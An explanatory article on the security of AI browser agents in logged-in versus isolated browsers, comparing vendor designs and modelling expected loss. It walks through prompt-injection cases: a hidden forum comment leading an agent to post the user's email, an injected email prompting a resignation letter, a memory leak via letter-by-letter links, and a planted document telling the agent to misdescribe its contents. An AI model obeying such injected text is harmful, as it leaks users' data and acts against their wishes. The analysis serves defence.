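# Browser agents in logged-in and isolated browsers: security risks and design tradeoffs

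## How a browser agent works and what a saved login gives it

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out a user's request by opening and reading web pages, clicking, typing and submitting information. People use these agents to compare flights, fill in forms or summarize long discussions. Some agents are part of an agentic browser, a web browser with an agent built in or added as an extension. Others control a separate browser on the user's computer or on a company's servers.

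A browser agent's security depends most on what the browser already holds when the agent starts. In logged-in browsing, the agent works in the user's own browser, where the user has already signed in to mail, shops and perhaps a bank, and sites treat the agent's actions as the user's. In isolated browsing, the agent works in a separate browser that starts without the user's cookies, passwords or open tabs. Logged-in browsing lets the agent do more for its user, but it also gives more access to anyone else who manages to steer the agent. This risk comes from how agents read pages, how websites remember people and how browsers keep websites apart.

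### The agent's loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It controls a browser through a program that developers call the harness, which turns the model's text into clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI's developer guide describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a task, carries out the actions the model outputs, and returns a screenshot of the result. Google describes much the same cycle for its own model.

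In OpenAI's example, the task is to open a panel of search filters if it is closed and then type "penguin" in the search box. At one point the model returns two actions, a left click at a given screen position and typing the word. The harness performs both, captures the screen again and sends the new image to the model, which then returns another action or a final answer. Other possible actions include scrolling, dragging, pressing a key and waiting. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short program, so that a single step can contain several actions.

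*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) points out that the user states the task once, at the start. After that, nearly everything new the model reads comes from web pages, most of them written by strangers.

The browser stores the logins separately from the conversation with the model, which contains the task and the steps so far. OpenAI warns developers that continuing a conversation does not restore a browser session or its login state. The same model, given the same request, can therefore reach a user's mailbox in one browser but only a sign-in page in another.

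### What the model reads

The harness can pass a page to the model as a picture, as text or as both. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by this choice. Vision-based agents use screenshots. Others use the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, or the accessibility tree, a condensed version that browsers build for screen readers.

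Condensing a page saves a lot of text. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a weight in kilograms takes more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines of accessibility tree. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints a wiki's home page in each format, and in the accessibility tree a link is reduced to a number, the word "link", its label and a note that it is clickable. The model can then use the number to say which element to act on. In an example from *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), the agent replies with the word "click" and the identifier 1582, which the harness matches to an element on the page. An agent that works from a screenshot has to give a position on the screen instead.

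The format also affects what an attacker can hide. A person won't see text that is off-screen or hidden by the page's styling, but it may still be in the DOM, and Kang and colleagues note that agents that read page structure can pick it up. Screenshots keep the agent closer to what a person sees, but they can also contain an attacker's instructions. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes instructions drawn as words inside an image, which an agent that reads only the DOM would miss. An agent that uses both formats is vulnerable to both attacks.

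### Session cookies and the profile

Web servers do not, by default, connect one request with the next. To keep a user signed in, a server sends the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and returns with later requests to that site. *Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), a draft revision of the internet standard, gives the example of a cookie named SID whose value is a 16-character string. After the user types a password once, the site accepts that string as proof of who is making each request. The draft suggests two weeks as a reasonable life for such a cookie, so a browser in daily use can be signed in to many accounts at once.

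The browser attaches the login cookie automatically, so an agent can use the login by opening the right address, without needing the password or reading the cookie. Sites can block scripts from reading a cookie, which makes it harder to steal, but this doesn't stop an agent from using the login through the browser.

A browser stores each user's data in a profile, which includes cookies, saved passwords, history, settings and extensions. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes that real agent systems keep a profile between sessions, so that logins survive, and can fill in saved credentials. An agent may therefore be able to log back in after a session expires. According to Shapira and colleagues, an agent that runs as an extension also inherits permissions the user has given to sites. If the user once let a video-meeting site use the camera, an attacker who steers the agent into a meeting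 on that site can turn the camera on.

An agent's authority is everything it can read or do in its current browser, whether or not the task needs it. Summarizing one public page requires almost no authority, but an agent doing so in a logged-in browser has the authority of every signed-in account.

A website has little to distinguish an agent's requests from the user's. When a mail server receives a request for the inbox, it checks the cookie, which is the same whether the user or the agent clicked. If the agent runs on the user's computer, the request may also come from the same browser and home network.

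Sites can look for other clues, which several studies from 2026 have found. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Technical details of the browser did little to separate agents that shared the same browser setup, but behaviour separated them much better. Some agents pasted whole strings where a person would type, or jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, caught one. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) also distinguished all six agents they tested from people, using traits of the network connection, the request and the browser.

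Sites can sometimes distinguish an agent from its user. The login check cannot do this, and the commercial screening in Wang and colleagues' test mostly failed to. Better detection would still leave the harder problem of determining whether the user wanted a click that software made.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser often has pages open from sites whose operators have no reason to trust each other, so it separates content by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. The scheme is the "http" or "https" at the front, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number, usually left out, that selects a service on the host.

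A discussion at forum.example/thread and a list of rules at forum.example/rules share an origin if both use https and the standard port, because their scheme, host and port all match. An inbox at mail.example/inbox has a different origin because its host is different. The http and https versions of the same page also have different origins because their schemes differ.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script from one origin reading or changing content from another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user with a bank and an attacker's website open side by side. Scripts on the attacker's page can run but cannot read the bank's page or its cookies. Barth explains that browsers still generally let one origin send requests to another, because blocking all such requests would also block ordinary links.

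The same-origin policy does not bind an agent the way it binds a script inside a page. The agent can read a page from one origin and type what it found into a page from another, just as browsers let a person copy an address from an email into a map. Hossen therefore describes the agent as a channel between origins that the browser would otherwise separate. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the policy becomes only as strong as the agent's resistance to malicious text.

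### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in content the agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. On the web, an attacker can put such text anywhere outsiders can write. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) mentions comments and reviews, and compares the technique to phishing.

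Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the web page in one stream of text and predicts what should come next. A well-designed database program, by contrast, keeps commands separate from data, so a customer's name can never run as a command. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority, or mark the page as untrusted. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but argues that they add a distinction the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

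Injected text can look like help with the task. Shapira and colleagues wrote injections of this kind, such as a fake system note recommending another page "for a more complete analysis". An agent with an open-ended job, like writing a summary, plans its own steps, and visiting the recommended page can pass for one of them.

Security researchers had a name for the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

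A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them, when they lack that authority themselves. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. Cookies can cause the same problem. Van Kesteren and Hofmann explain that the address in a request is separate from the cookie that authorizes it, so an attacker can choose the address while the browser supplies the cookie.

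In the older form of this trick, a malicious page makes the browser send a forged request. Websites defend against it by checking that the request came from their own form. Hossen points out that this check does not help against a misled agent, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it properly. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage a misled model can do. Taking away the saved logins is one way to do that.

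### A forum thread and a mailbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a public forum thread. An attacker with no access to the user's computer or accounts has posted a comment in the thread, and it contains text that the page's styling hides from human readers. The hidden text claims that the thread continues by email, and that a complete summary requires opening the user's webmail, finding the latest message and posting it as a reply. Suppose the agent reads this text and acts on it.

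In a logged-in browser, the agent opens the webmail address, and the browser attaches the session cookie. The mail server finds a valid session and returns the inbox. On the next turn of the loop, the harness passes the inbox to the model along with the original task. The agent opens the latest message, goes back to the forum and pastes the message text into the reply box. The user has an account there too, so the forum accepts the post, and the attacker can read the email by reloading the thread. The same-origin policy doesn't block this, because no script tries to read across origins. A confirmation, which is a pause in which the user must approve an action, might stop the agent before it posts.

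In an isolated browser, the same comment misleads the agent, and it opens the same webmail address. But the browser has no cookie to attach, so the mail server returns a sign-in page, and the agent has no password to enter. It may give up and write the summary, or it may tell the user that it needs access to the mailbox. In that case, the outcome depends on whether the user signs in.

The attack failed in the isolated browser because the agent had no authority over the mailbox, not because the model's judgment was better. Even with that authority, the attack would have failed without an exfiltration path, a route by which data the agent has read can reach the attacker. Here, that route was the forum reply. Isolation still leaves other things exposed, including whatever the user gives the agent for the task. Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack on a real product. Hossen cites a disclosure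 in which a comment on a public page led an agentic browser, asked only for a summary, to fetch a one-time password from the user's signed-in mailbox and post it back.

The sign-in page also blocks legitimate tasks. If the user had asked the agent to summarize the thread and email the result to a colleague, the agent in the logged-in browser could have done it, while the agent in the isolated browser would have stopped to ask for a login.

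Logged-in and isolated browsing are best understood as two ends of a range, and an agent's place on it can change during a single task. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser, agents that open a clean browser on the user's computer, and agents that run in a remote browser with no access to the user's machine. Even in a clean browser, the user can sign in to a site partway through a task, and some remote services keep that login for next time. Conversely, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's now-retired browser, had a logged-out mode in which the agent started without the user's accounts.

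## The browser arrangements that makers document

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity offer browser agents. OpenAI and Anthropic let the same agent work in more than one browser. The choice of browser determines which session cookies the agent can use. The companies use help pages, developer guides and release notes to describe where each browser runs, which logins it holds and what it keeps after a task.

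A company knows how it designed its own product, so these pages are good evidence of what a browser is supposed to do, but they can't show whether a limit holds under attack. For example, OpenAI says that a separate model checks sign-in requests for phishing. This establishes that the check exists, but only testing could show how many fake sign-in pages get past it. The pages also go out of date quickly. In under seven weeks, one of OpenAI's browsers went from refusing every login to remembering logins.

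### From Atlas to several browsers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025 as a browser with a built-in agent. Users browsed in Atlas while signed in to their usual sites and could hand a task to the agent in the same browser. For tasks that needed no accounts, they could choose logged-out mode, which OpenAI offered as a way to limit the agent's access to sensitive data and its ability to act as the user.

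Logged-out mode applied to the agent's task, while the rest of Atlas stayed signed in. An incognito window, by contrast, kept the user's own browsing out of the saved history and separate from their ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, described the change as a reshuffle more than a retreat. The new ChatGPT desktop app had a built-in browser that could log in to accounts, and a separate cloud browser ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's Chrome extension, launched in May, already let agents use people's existing browsers (Neowin, *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows*).

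OpenAI gave inconsistent accounts of what would happen to the logins saved in Atlas. The release notes told users they could export cookies and passwords to the desktop app. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* mentioned export options "where available", but its troubleshooting section said that no other browser could import cookies or active sessions. After the shutdown, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* told people to sign in to websites again. Anyone who did move their cookies would have started with their old logins already in the "separate" browser.

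OpenAI also warns former users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas deletes its browser memories (the notes it kept about their browsing) or its cookies, so saved access can remain after the browser is removed.

### OpenAI's three current options

The built-in browser runs on the user's computer, inside the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that it has its own browser state and does not use the user's Chrome profile. The user can still sign in to sites there, save passwords, use autofill and add extensions, and can clear the cookies and logins afterwards in the app's settings.

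This browser was once much closer to full isolation. *In-app browser*, OpenAI's May 2026 guide for users of its coding tool Codex, said that the browser did not support signed-in pages, cookies or extensions, and recommended it for public pages and for previewing websites under development. Two months later, the version in the new desktop app could log in to accounts.

On 31 August OpenAI added site tools, functions that a website offers directly to an agent. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, these tools use the signed-in session in the built-in browser and may do things that the visible page does not allow. OpenAI acknowledges that the tools bring new risks of prompt injection and data exfiltration. They do not work through the Chrome extension, so the agent can use them in its separate browser but not in the user's own.

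OpenAI's Codex extension for Chrome puts the agent in the user's existing profile. In *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI recommends it for sites such as Gmail, Salesforce and a company's internal tools, where the agent needs a login the user already has. The extension does not need the password for a site where the user is already signed in, and the login stays in the profile afterwards, as after ordinary browsing. Since the end of August, the extension has also worked in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

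When a user installs OpenAI's extension, Chrome may ask them to let it "read and change all your data on all websites" and access their bookmarks, downloads, browsing history from all signed-in devices and the tool that developers use to inspect pages. OpenAI adds narrower controls. By default, the agent asks before it uses each new site, and the user can allow the site for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse. The agent asks separately for browsing history, and the user cannot grant that access permanently. Because Chrome has already granted the extension access to every site, these narrower limits depend on OpenAI's software working as intended.

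The cloud browser runs on a remote computer that OpenAI operates. It is part of ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, and can keep running after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI's current *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the browser keeps its own cookies and sessions and does not use the tabs, history, saved passwords or logins on the user's device.

Websites can recognize this browser more easily than an agent working in someone's own profile. In *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI explains that the cloud browser signs its requests cryptographically so that a site can confirm they came from ChatGPT. The site can then decide whether to admit the agent without having to identify it by typing speed or pointer movements. OpenAI warns that a site that works normally in the user's own browser may still block the cloud browser.

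### Anthropic's two browsers

Anthropic offers a similar choice in Cowork, its service for handing longer tasks to its Claude models. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser that opens in a side panel of the Claude Desktop app. The Cowork session runs in the cloud, but the browser runs on the user's computer, so the app has to be open and online for Claude to use it. The user can follow and direct the task from a phone while the pages load on that computer.

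The built-in browser starts with none of the user's logins, but when it first opens, it offers to import cookies from another browser. The user chooses the browser and sees a list of sites, all selected by default. Banking, email and sign-in provider sites are labeled and appear first, and the user has to deselect any sites they do not want to include.

If the user accepts the list unchanged, the isolated browser receives the logins for every site on it, so Claude needs no passwords. Claude would then have much the same authority over those sites as an agent in the original browser. The labels help a careful user, but leaving every site unselected by default would also have protected users in a hurry. Import works from Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium and Firefox on macOS and Linux, but only from Firefox on Windows. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization's owner can turn import off.

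The user can also sign in to sites one at a time. Anthropic says Claude remembers these logins and can use them in later Cowork sessions on the same computer. The company advises users to be deliberate about signing in, especially to sites that handle money or personal information.

The Claude in Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, with the accounts already signed in there. Developers can also connect it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In that setup, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, Claude opens new tabs for its work but shares the browser's login. The new tabs keep the agent's pages separate from the user's but don't remove any cookies.

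Anthropic says both browsers use the same safeguards. Claude asks before it first acts on a site, high-risk sites are off limits, and safety checks compare each action with the user's request. So the main documented difference is which logins Claude starts with.

### Gemini in Chrome, Comet and the overall comparison

Google and Perplexity built their agents into browsers that people use themselves. Gemini in Chrome works in the user's profile and can act on sites where the user is signed in. Google said in December 2025 that the model has no direct access to saved passwords, and that Chrome asks the user before using one to sign in. Google also restricts which sites' content the agent can use and has a second model check the agent's actions.

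Perplexity released Comet in July 2025. Like Atlas, it is a complete browser, so its agent can use the logins that the user has created in Comet or imported from another browser. The agent has very little authority if someone installs Comet only to try it and signs in to nothing, but it soon gains a great deal if Comet becomes their everyday browser.

| Browser | Where it runs | Logins it holds | How passwords are handled | What remains after a task | When the agent uses it |
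|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT built-in browser | User's computer, in the desktop app | Its own | User enters them in the browser or uses autofill | Cookies and logins, until expiry or clearing | Public pages and work kept inside the app |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | OpenAI's remote computers | Its own | Secure form, hidden from the model | Cookies and logins, until expiry or clearing | ChatGPT Work chooses it for suitable web tasks |
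| ChatGPT browser extension | User's computer, in their own browser | The user's | Not needed for existing logins | The user's normal profile | Tasks that need an existing login |
| Claude built-in browser | User's computer, in Claude Desktop | Its own, plus any imported | User signs in or imports cookies | Logins, for later sessions on that computer | Default for people without the Chrome extension |
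| Claude in Chrome | User's computer, in Chrome | The user's | Not needed for existing logins | The user's normal profile | Default for people who already use the extension |
| Gemini in Chrome | User's computer, in Chrome | The user's | Chrome can fill a saved password after asking | The user's normal profile | Tasks the user gives Gemini in Chrome |
| Perplexity Comet | User's computer, in Comet | Those created in or brought to Comet | Not needed for existing logins | The user's Comet profile | Tasks the user gives Comet's agent |

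Where a browser runs does not determine how much the agent can reach. Claude's built-in browser, which runs on the user's own computer, and ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a server, may each be logged in to a bank account or to no accounts at all.

### How the cloud browser gained logins

When the cloud browser launched in July 2026, it worked only on public pages, according to that month's version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It did not accept credentials, use password managers, sign in to websites or complete payments. If a site required any of these steps, the task stopped. The browser could save cookies, but OpenAI said that these cookies did not allow it to sign in.

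OpenAI removed the central restriction on 25 August, when it announced in its release notes that ChatGPT Work could complete tasks on some websites that require a login. Its examples included booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office, signing up for a utility plan, and checking the cost of blood tests through an insurer's website. Sign-in was available on the Plus and Pro plans and worked with password managers, and users could stay signed in for future tasks.

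OpenAI confirms the change on its current help page. It says that a login "will persist for future tasks until it expires", although elsewhere on the page it says only that a session "may remain active". Payments, which the July version ruled out, are now among the actions that ChatGPT asks users to confirm.

The product's name and the title of its help page stayed the same, so testers in July and September could both have reported on "the ChatGPT cloud browser" while testing quite different systems. In July, an attacker who tricked the agent into opening the user's webmail would have reached a sign-in page. By September, the same attack could have reached an open inbox if the user had signed in to webmail for an earlier task.

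Even in the July version, whose browser held no logins, the agent could reach some private data. OpenAI suggested having the agent track a package using information from a connected email account. ChatGPT reads such an account through a separate connection that the user has approved, so the browser needs no email cookie. The agent could therefore read a private message through that connection and type into a public web form through the browser.

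### Why a hidden password does not protect the session

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare the plans available in their utility account. When the agent in the cloud browser reaches the sign-in page, it pauses and asks the user for help. The review model checks the request and where the credentials would go, and the user can inspect the web address and a preview of the form.

The user then types the username and password into a secure form. OpenAI says that these go directly to the remote browser, that the model cannot see them and that ChatGPT does not store them. Once the utility site accepts them, and a security code if the account requires one, the remote browser holds a session cookie. As in any signed-in browser, the agent can then use the account without the password, and an attacker who misleads the agent can do the same.

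Hiding the password still prevents some serious harm. The model cannot repeat the password in a conversation or type it into a malicious site. An attacker cannot try it on other sites where the user may have reused it, or log in with it months later. Many sites also require the current password to set a new one, which makes it harder for a misled agent to lock the user out.

None of this limits what the agent can do on pages that the session already opens. It may be able to read and send messages in a mailbox, or look at past orders and change a delivery address in a shop. A security code sent to the user's phone offers no further protection if the site requests it only at sign-in, because the user has already supplied it. Confirmations are a separate safeguard that may still stop some actions, regardless of who saw the password.

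news.baeke.info (2026) summarized tests by the developer Simon Willison, in which the browser in ChatGPT Work could fill in forms and run scripts on a page's contents. It could also hand control to users so they could enter passwords and security codes without passing them through the model.

OpenAI promises to hide credentials from the model only when users enter them in the secure form. The promise does not cover passwords that users type after taking over the cloud browser from a stuck agent, and OpenAI advises using the secure form for credentials. For the desktop app's built-in browser, OpenAI tells users to enter credentials in the browser and never in the chat, but it does not promise that the model can't see them. Anthropic's guide to its own built-in browser doesn't promise this either.

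The saved session raises a concern that the secure form does not address. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, published the day after the August update, pointed out that the session cookie is now stored on a remote computer. Anyone who obtained a working copy of the cookie might get into the account without the password or a security code. An attacker who can mislead the agent could misuse the logged-in session without copying the cookie.

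The risk also continues after the task that required the login. If the user signs in on Monday to compare utility plans and asks for a forum summary on Thursday, the utility session may still be open, and the agent could use it even though the summary doesn't require it. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, but OpenAI does not explain whether a site the user approved on Monday still counts as new on Thursday.

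The user can end the session by clearing the cloud browser's saved data for one site or all sites. Signing out on a laptop usually ends only the laptop's session, because the cloud browser has a different cookie. Clearing data for all sites before a task that needs no accounts is now the closest equivalent to Atlas's logged-out mode, but the user has to remember to do it.

OpenAI's newer payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, limits how a credential can be used as well as hiding it. OpenAI introduced Wallet in November 2026 in the Filipino edition of its release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), for its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number, and the agent never sees the real one. Before each payment, the user reviews the shop, the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A session cookie isn't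 tied to a particular action, so once the user has signed in, it can authorize many requests that the user never sees.

### Which browser a task ends up in

In Anthropic's Cowork, people who already use the Claude in Chrome extension keep it as their default for web tasks, and everyone else gets the built-in browser. Users without the extension therefore start with fewer logins exposed, while those who use it stay in their logged-in browser unless they change the setting.

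In OpenAI's products, the choice of browser depends more on the device and the task. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Work decides when to use the cloud browser and may use a connected app instead. In the desktop app, the user can type "@Browser" to request the built-in browser or "@Chrome" to request their own, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. OpenAI advises Codex users to try the built-in browser first for pages that need no login.

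A sign-in page tends to move the task to a browser with more authority. The user can log in to the separate browser or switch to Chrome, which OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest when an existing session there would help. Both options are convenient when the task needs the account, but an attacker could exploit them. In the forum example, the hidden comment sends the agent to the user's webmail. At the sign-in page, the agent might ask the user to log in or propose switching to Chrome, and either request could look like a normal part of the job.

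Anthropic says that if the user's preferred browser is unavailable, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one without waiting for an answer. Claude asks before switching only if the user named a particular browser in the request. Someone who chose the built-in browser to keep Claude away from their accounts could therefore start a task from a phone while the desktop app is closed, and Claude might carry it out in Chrome with all of their logins.

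## Which risks isolation removes and which it leaves

An agent that starts without logins can do less harm when someone misleads it. The reduction depends on how often agents encounter hostile text, how often they obey it, and what else they can reach. Security principles help identify which safeguards affect each of these factors, but they don't give the rates.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from prompt injection during a single task is the sum of the expected losses for each of the user's assets. An asset is anything the user could lose, such as a private mailbox, money in a shop account or a correct answer.

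Expected loss = sum over all assets of (M × O × R × T × L)

- M is the chance that the agent meets hostile text aimed at the asset. In the forum example, this is the chance that the thread contains the hidden comment.
- O is the chance that the agent obeys the text and goes looking for the email.
- R is the chance that the asset is within the agent's reach, which here means that the webmail opens without a sign-in page.
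- T is the chance that the harmful step gets through, so that the email appears in the forum.
- L is the loss if it does.

Each chance assumes that the steps before it have already happened. Halving any one term halves the expected loss for that asset, and a zero in any term removes it. The usual safeguards act on different terms:

| Measure | Term it lowers | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the agent off unfamiliar sites | M | Familiar sites also carry strangers' comments |
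| Training the model to ignore injected text | O | Attackers find new wording |
| Isolated browsing | R | The user signs in |
| Confirmations | T | The user approves the harmful step |
| Closing exfiltration paths | T, for theft | The attacker wants damage, not data |
| Spending limits on an account | L | The account holds something other than money |

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. Suppose that the agent encounters a hostile comment in one task in 1,000, that it obeys one such comment in 100, and that half of the harmful steps get past the confirmations. The comment targets every account in the profile, and losing control of each service costs the user $1,000. The comment can also make the agent return a false summary, which costs the user $20. Confirmations don't prevent false summaries.

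For each signed-in service, the expected loss per task is 0.001 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 × $1,000, or half a cent. Over 1,000 tasks, the totals are:

| Services signed in | Loss from accounts | Loss from false summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | $50.00 | $0.20 | $50.20 |
| One | $5.00 | $0.20 | $5.20 |
| None | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Only the 1% for obedience is similar to a published figure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser extension and calls it a meaningful risk.

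A model that obeyed only one hostile comment in 1,000 would reduce the ten-service total to $5.02. This is slightly lower than the total after signing out of nine services, because the model would also return fewer false summaries. In this calculation, training can substitute for isolation. But the user can check R by looking at which accounts are open, and can't check O in the same way because it depends partly on attacks that nobody has written yet.

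The example's least realistic assumption is that losing any of the accounts costs the same. A mailbox is usually worth more than a shop account because other services send password resets to it, and Shapira and colleagues list forced resets among the ways an attacker could take over accounts. Suppose that losing the mailbox costs $5,500 and losing each of the other nine services costs $500. The expected account loss for a profile signed in to all ten services is still $50, but for a profile signed in only to the mailbox it is $27.50. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, advises companies to keep email, cloud consoles and source code out of agents' profiles. Borah works for a security vendor, but the arithmetic supports the advice.

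### How small rates accumulate

If an agent has a 1% chance of obeying each hostile comment it reads, the chance that it obeys at least one out of 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With the invented numbers, an agent given 1,000 tasks a year by one user would encounter about one hostile comment a year, so a company with 100 such users could have 100 encounters in a year.

The 63% assumes that each encounter independently has a 1% chance of a successful attack. That is doubtful in a company where everyone uses the same model, because wording that works on one person's agent will probably work on a colleague's. In the extreme case, one attacker copies a single comment everywhere, and it works either every time or never. The company then has a 1% chance of 100 successful attacks and a 99% chance of none. The expected number of successes is still one, as with independent encounters, but losses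 are rarer and much larger.

According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-control test without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Repeated attempts helped attackers a great deal, but some attacks kept failing. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate within 200 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%.

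### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent in a logged-in browser has all three by default. In the forum example, the mailbox holds the private data, the comment is the untrusted content, and the reply box lets the agent send data out.

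Isolation removes the agent's access to the private data behind the user's logins. The agent still reads untrusted content, because its job involves reading strangers' pages. It can also still send data out, since opening a web address sends that address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain stolen text.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reaches a similar result by tracing four data flows: outside text entering the conversation, private data entering it from the user's sites, the conversation changing the user's browser state, and data leaving for the wider internet. A separate browser blocks the two flows that involve the user's sites and browser state. An attacker can still combine the other two to leak whatever the conversation already contains.

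Willison usually prefers to block the ways data can leave an AI system, because for most systems this removes the least usefulness. In June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. Such a limit makes a browser agent lose more of its usefulness, because an agent that can open only approved addresses can't follow search results to other sites. An isolated agent can still browse the open web but has no access to the user's accounts.

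Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Under the rule, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms. To satisfy the rule, Meta would run the assistant's browser in a sandbox (a restricted environment) without preloaded session data.

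Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because an attacker can do harm without stealing anything. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's automated attacker found. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply while a malicious email was in the inbox. The agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

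This attack did not need to send any data to the attacker. One of Meta's suggested limits, sending mail only to trusted recipients, might not have helped either, because most people would count their own chief executive as trusted. A browser with no mail login would have prevented the resignation, but also the out-of-office reply.

### What remains in an isolated browser

Users often have to give the agent private data for a task, such as a passport number and home address to book a flight or a CV to apply for jobs. The agent has this data whichever browser it uses, and a hostile page can disguise a request for it as another form field. For its research assistant, Meta advises limiting private information beyond the user's prompt and telling the user how the agent might share it.

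Chat memory can expose data the user did not supply for the task. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's ordinary chat service, which remembers facts from earlier conversations and can fetch web pages. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude could open, to keep it from adding private data to an address the attacker chose. Paul got around this with a site whose links let Claude spell out information one letter at a time, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. The attack needed no website login, so an empty cookie store would not have prevented it. Connected apps create the same problem on a larger scale. Before OpenAI's cloud browser accepted any logins, for example, it could already draw on a connected email account to track packages.

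An attacker can make an agent give false answers without access to private data. In an example from OpenAI, hidden text in an apartment listing makes the agent recommend the apartment regardless of what the user asked for. Researchers at Trail of Bits used a planted document to make an agent answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The document also contained an instruction to describe it as a text about butterflies if the user asked for a summary, which would have made the manipulation harder to notice. The user may then act on a false answer in their own browser, for instance by paying a deposit on the apartment. Meta states that its rule does not cover this kind of misinformation.

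An attacker can also stop the agent from finishing its task. Shapira and colleagues used text in an image to tell OpenOperator, an agent that runs in an isolated remote browser, that refreshing the page would show more content. The agent kept refreshing for several minutes and then crashed. This is usually a nuisance for the user, although a missed booking deadline could be expensive.

Where the isolated browser runs matters more for the remaining risks. Anthropic lists file downloads among the actions an attacker can exploit. A harmful file that the agent downloads to the user's computer can do damage there if someone opens it, while one downloaded in a remote browser would first have to be transferred to that computer.

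The browser itself can have security flaws. Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could use injected text to send the agent to a page that exploits one of these flaws. An exploit that broke out of a local browser could reach the user's files and perhaps their everyday browser, including its cookies, while one that broke out of a remote browser would reach the provider's computer first.

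An attacker may not need such a flaw to reach the user's files if the browser runs locally. Shapira and colleagues asked Browser Use, an agent that opens a clean browser on the user's machine, to summarize a web page. The agent followed instructions in a comment on the page, opened a system file on the computer and submitted its contents to the researchers' server. The clean profile had removed the user's logins, but the agent could still read the computer's files.

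A browser on the user's computer can also expose the local network, because it can often open addresses that are unreachable from the public internet, such as a router's settings page or a company's internal site. Some of these pages are open to any device on the network without a login. A remote browser normally can't reach them unless the provider or the user's company has set up a connection.

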